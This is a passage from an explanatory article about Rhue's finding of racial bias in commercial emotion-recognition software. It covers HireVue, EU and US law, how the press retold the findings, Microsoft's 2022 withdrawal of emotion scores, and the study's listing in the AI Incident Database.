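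The announcement covered only "new" assessments. It gave no end date for those that employers were already using, and the company had thousands of customised models. One lawsuit suggests that some of the old ones stayed in use. According to HR Dive (2024), a man who applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS in January 2021 alleged that HireVue had used another company's software, Affectiva, to track expressions including smiles, smirks and contempt in his interview. CVS settled, so no court ruled on the allegation.

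HireVue said in 2025 that its interview scoring now uses only the words a candidate says, and ignores facial expressions, body language and tone of voice. An undated HireVue help page still says the company analyses facial expressions and eye movements, but that page is probably out of date.

The company did not give racial bias as its reason. Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, wrote that software had become so much better at analysing language that video added little to its predictions. The chief executive, Kevin Parker, told Wired that facial analysis had added some value but "wasn't worth the concern". The decision ended the best-known example of the practice Rhue feared, but it did not confirm or refute her claim about bias.

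Removing facial analysis also does not settle whether an automated interview is fair. Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025) describes a complaint that the American Civil Liberties Union filed against the software company Intuit, alleging that an AI interviewing platform had a disparate impact by race.

### Other uses

Other companies besides HireVue also used AI to assess job applicants. Scientific American described how Airtame, a firm with about 100 employees, hired the Munich company Retorio to assess applicants from 60-second video answers. Retorio's software analysed each applicant's face, voice and words, turned them into a personality profile, and gave recruiters a ranked list. In South Korea, AI interviews had become common enough that job coaches rehearsed them with clients.

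The evidence on security is less specific. The same article says that organisations were using or testing systems to detect threats at border checkpoints, which could mean anything from a short trial to routine screening. It describes the situation around 2021 and does not establish how many travellers, if any, guards now stop because of an emotion score.

The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports, based on patent records, that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are among the companies interested in data on how people feel at work. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patents are weak evidence that any of them is scoring employees' emotions.

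### What the law forbids

The European Union has gone further than Rhue asked. Its AI Act bans systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*) in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's explanatory text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives therapeutic use as an example of the exception. It also refers to "situations related to the workplace", which would naturally include a job interview. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur.

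The ban does not cover most of Rhue's security example. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that emotion recognition outside work and education is generally "high-risk", meaning it is legal if the companies involved meet certain duties. The ban also seems to cover only emotions, not intentions, so a seller might try to avoid it by labelling a worker as likely to steal instead of angry.

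The high-risk duties have not started because an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists recruitment and emotion recognition among those systems. The amendment left the workplace ban in place. One of the postponed duties is human oversight, which did poorly in Rhue's experiments.

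American applicants have had to rely on narrower laws. Illinois requires employers to get a candidate's consent before AI analyses an interview video, which partly addresses Rhue's complaint about invisibility. Illinois also has a law restricting the collection of biometric data. In February 2024 a federal court let most of a case against HireVue under that law proceed, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Deyerler v. HireVue Expands Biometric Privacy Law to AI Video Interview Platform*. But in January 2026 three applicants dropped their biometric claims against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection*. The CVS applicant relied on a Massachusetts law against lie detector tests, arguing that software scoring his integrity was such a test.

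New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to the accountability Rhue had in mind. According to HireVue's guide, an employer must have a current bias audit of its automated hiring tool, publish the results and give candidates ten days' notice. The guide adds that the law may apply when a score is the primary or most significant criterion. An employer that treats the score as one input among several might not have to meet these requirements, even though the score could still sway the recruiter who sees it.

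## How the press and researchers retold the findings from 2019 to 2026

Rhue's article reached readers beyond The Conversation because the site's Creative Commons licence lets other outlets reprint its articles for free. Singularity Hub, a technology site, ran it on 11 January 2019. The Next Web's *Facial recognition struggles to interpret the emotions of black faces* (2019) is the same article under a new headline, and Blavity, a news site for Black Americans, also carried it under Rhue's name. The Next Web and Blavity changed at most a few words. Both copied the two players' reversed happiness scores, and the caption in each misspells Darren Collison's name as "Collision".

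Much of what looks like wide coverage of the study is Rhue's own account of her work.

The Next Web's headline also makes a different claim from the original one. Software fails a bias test if it treats two groups differently, whereas software that "struggles to interpret" Black faces is getting those faces wrong. Rhue's second paragraph contains almost the same words as The Next Web's headline, but her study could not show whose scores were closer to the truth.

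### How the wording changed

Some journalists wrote their own accounts. Scientific American's reporter did the most work, quoting Rhue and asking Microsoft and Face++ for comment. Neither company replied, so it is unclear whether either ever checked its own scores for the gap she described. No outlet appears to have rerun the test, although the portraits were public and Microsoft's service was open to new customers until June 2022.

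Other accounts were further from the source. The Next Web's *Can AI read your emotions?* (2021) quotes a video by Dovetail Labs, a research consultancy whose website lets visitors try emotion recognition on themselves. The writer tried it and complained that it had wrongly labelled a face "sad". One person's face cannot test for racial bias, though the complaint about accuracy may be fair. The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance*, from May 2026, covers Rhue's study in a single parenthesis.

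| Outlet | Date | Claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | April 2021 | The systems read Black men as angrier "no matter what their expression" | Levels of smiling became all expressions |
| Scientific American | 2021 | Face++ saw Black players as angry "twice as often" | An average score became a count |
| Smith Brain Trust | August 2022 | Both services saw "more negative emotion" in Black players | Almost nothing |
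| Baltimore Sun | September 2022 | Three services showed racial disparities | Amazon's service joined the original two |
| The Atlantic | May 2026 | The software found Black players "angrier than their white teammates" | The whole league became teammates, and contempt dropped out |

The Next Web's version changes the meaning most. Rhue compared players who were smiling to different degrees, so her portraits could not show how the software handles every other expression. Even for smiles, the claim is too broad because it omits the exception for Microsoft in Rhue's abstract, which her own article had also left out. The video's makers went further by replacing smiling with expression, and the writer then concluded that "emotion recognition systems are racist", which covers every product on the market.

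Scientific American made a change that is easier to miss, writing that Face++ saw Black players as angry "twice as often." A reader would take this to mean that the program labeled twice as many Black players angry. Rhue compared average scores and did not report that count, which would matter most to a guard who stops people with a particular label. For example, suppose a program gives every white player an anger score of 4 and every Black player a score of 8, and rates all of them above 80 for happiness. The Black players' average anger score is twice as high, but the program would not label anyone angry.

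The magazine also presented the threefold gap in contempt as a finding about ambiguous expressions. In Rhue's article, that figure is an average over all the portraits, and the finding about ambiguous faces is separate.

The Atlantic's use of "teammates" is a smaller error, as Rhue does not say in her account that she compared men on the same team. Leaving out contempt matters more, because it makes a finding about one service sound like a finding about the technology in general. But the magazine was more careful than Rhue about smiling. It said the software rated Black players as angrier "in some cases" when they smiled, which allows for Microsoft's result.

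The third service mentioned in the Baltimore Sun came from further research by Rhue, probably the work behind her later anchoring experiment, which also used three services. Readers could mistake it for part of the 2018 study. Government Technology also described the three-service test. Biometric Update objected to the term "facial recognition" in that account, remarking drily that the match rates, which measure how well software identifies people, were "not reported".

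At least one retelling omitted Rhue's name. Purdy, Zealley and Maseli wrote in *The Risks of Using AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, a Harvard Business Review article, that "one study" had found more negative scores for "people of certain ethnicities". Most of the sentence matches Rhue's article word for word, so she is almost certainly the source. But "certain ethnicities" suggests a result about several ethnic groups, when she had compared only Black and white men.

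Her university's business school summarized the findings better than most of the press did. Its summary stays close to the wording of her abstract and reports the two services' results separately.

### Microsoft's withdrawal in 2022

On 21 June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the emotion scores Rhue had tested. Microsoft (2022) gave three reasons: scientists do not agree on a definition of "emotions"; inferences from faces may not carry over from one use, region or demographic group to another; and this kind of software raises particular privacy concerns. In a companion post, Microsoft added that customers could misuse the scores in ways that exposed people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services, much as Rhue had warned.

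Microsoft also retired its estimates of gender, age, smiling, facial hair, hair and makeup. Anyone could still use the basic functions that find a face in a picture and locate its landmarks, but customers who wanted to identify people now had to apply for access. Although the company had stopped selling emotion scores for general use, it still thought they could be valuable in some settings. It said it would keep using the retired features in controlled tools for people with disabilities, such as its app Seeing AI.

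Microsoft announced the decision three and a half years after Rhue posted her study, which had found a racial gap in the product, so the timing is weak evidence that her work prompted it. The decision was part of a new company-wide standard for AI, which followed a review that had begun two years earlier, according to Fortune. Reuters' *Microsoft stops selling emotion-reading tech, limits face recognition* (2022) describes the decision alongside similar moves by other large cloud companies, at a time when American and European lawmakers were considering legal limits.

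In a passage on speech-to-text software, Microsoft's post also described a March 2020 academic study that had found error rates nearly twice as high for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft said the study had exposed a weakness in its testing, and that it had hired a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied speech. When discussing emotion-reading software, the post referred only to "experts inside and outside the company".

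Those experts may well have read Rhue, and the point about demographic groups fits her findings. But the first reason is closer to the objection from Barrett, whose team's review had appeared in the meantime. Microsoft's response also fits Barrett's objection better. The company tried to narrow the racial gap in its speech software but withdrew the emotion scores, which makes more sense if it doubted that the scores meant much for anyone.

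### Entry 454: can an audit be an incident?

Rhue's findings also appear in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI has allegedly harmed someone or nearly done so. Entry 454, *Emotion Detection Models Showed Disparate Performance along Racial Lines*, lists Megvii and Microsoft as the companies that allegedly developed and deployed the software, and "Black people" as those it harmed. The editors attached the abstract of the 2018 study and the 2019 article. Rhue wrote both about the same test, so the entry adds no independent evidence.

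The editors wrote in their summary that the software gave Black faces negative emotions "more often", which turns a finding about averages into one about counts, as Scientific American had also done. They dated the incident to 9 November 2018, but a classification on the same page gives December, the month Rhue posted her paper. Neither date refers to a particular person losing a job or being stopped by a guard.

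The entry is hard to classify as an incident because Rhue chose the portraits and ran them through the software herself. As far as her account shows, nobody used the scores to make a decision about any of the players. The database's "issue" category seems to fit better. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, defined an issue as an alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected". One of their examples was research showing that small changes to a street sign could fool image software. They did not count it as an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

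Khoa Lam, one of the three, also edited entry 454. The archive held just over 400 incidents in December 2022, so he probably worked on the entry around then or soon after, when the new category already existed.

The current rules are more explicit. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to file a study as an issue if it reports a statistical disparity without identifiable events. In hiring and similar areas, a concern becomes an incident when "an identifiable person or cohort" has faced a consequential decision. By that test, Rhue's study is an issue. It is still listed as an incident, but this doesn't mean the editors disagree, because Atherton and McGregor advise them to correct old entries through planned projects instead of one at a time.

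There is a case for leaving the entry where it is. Both services were commercial products, and a gap like the one Rhue reported could have harmed many people who never learned that software had scored them. If the database includes only cases with a known victim, it will miss the kind of harm she called invisible, which an audit may be the only way to find. The guide allows exceptions to its defaults, and the database records allegations, so an entry does not require proof that anyone was harmed.

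Still, "yet to occur or be detected" describes such hidden harm. Filing the study as an issue would keep it in the archive without implying that someone had found a victim. The label matters because researchers count these entries, and in a simple tally Rhue's audit and a fatal car crash each count as one.

### Matching the entry to Microsoft's filings

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) use the entry in this way in *Whose Risks Count?*. American securities law requires listed companies to warn investors about risks that could matter to them, and the team wanted to know whether these warnings cover the harms AI causes. They sorted 9,001 incidents from three databases, along with companies' warnings, into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a company's filings from before and after. In half of those cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either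 before or after the incident.

Entry 454 is the first worked example in their November 2026 preprint, and it falls in the other half. Microsoft had warned in its annual report of 3 August 2018 that "datasets may be insufficient or contain biased information", and it left the warning unchanged in its next quarterly report, in January 2019. The researchers therefore classed the incident as "covered", meaning that the company disclosed the type of risk both before and after it. This was unusual at the time. Before 2024, companies failed to disclose the relevant risk in 120 of 141 incidents involving discrimination or toxic content that demeaned a group.

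Microsoft's warning covered the incident only loosely. It was about AI in general and mentioned neither emotion scores nor race. The harms it named were legal liability, lost competitiveness and damage to the brand. Someone whose face the software had misread would have learned nothing from it. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method is lenient. When they checked 94 covered incidents, their main coder judged that the company's warning described the same kind of system or use in only 46. They conclude that filings record risks to companies rather than harms to the public, and Microsoft's passage fits that description.

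The match also depends on when the harm began. The researchers prefer to date an incident from that point, but for entry 454 they had only the date in the database. Rhue's test shows how the software behaved when she ran it, but the bias may have appeared earlier. If Face API was already scoring Black faces this way before August 2018, the harm came before the warning, and the incident should not count as covered.

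Megvii, whose service showed the more persistent gap, drops out of the comparison, which includes only companies that file with the American regulator.

Allmendinger and colleagues also recorded the deployer in each incident, meaning the organisation that used the software. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned these labels, and people checked a sample. The database had listed Megvii and Microsoft as deployers, but the model labelled them as providers and gave the deployer as "the study's author", because Rhue had run the pictures through the software. That reading is reasonable, since her audit is the only use of the software in the record. If the entry had described a rejected applicant or a traveller stopped at a border, the deployer would have been an employer or a border agency.
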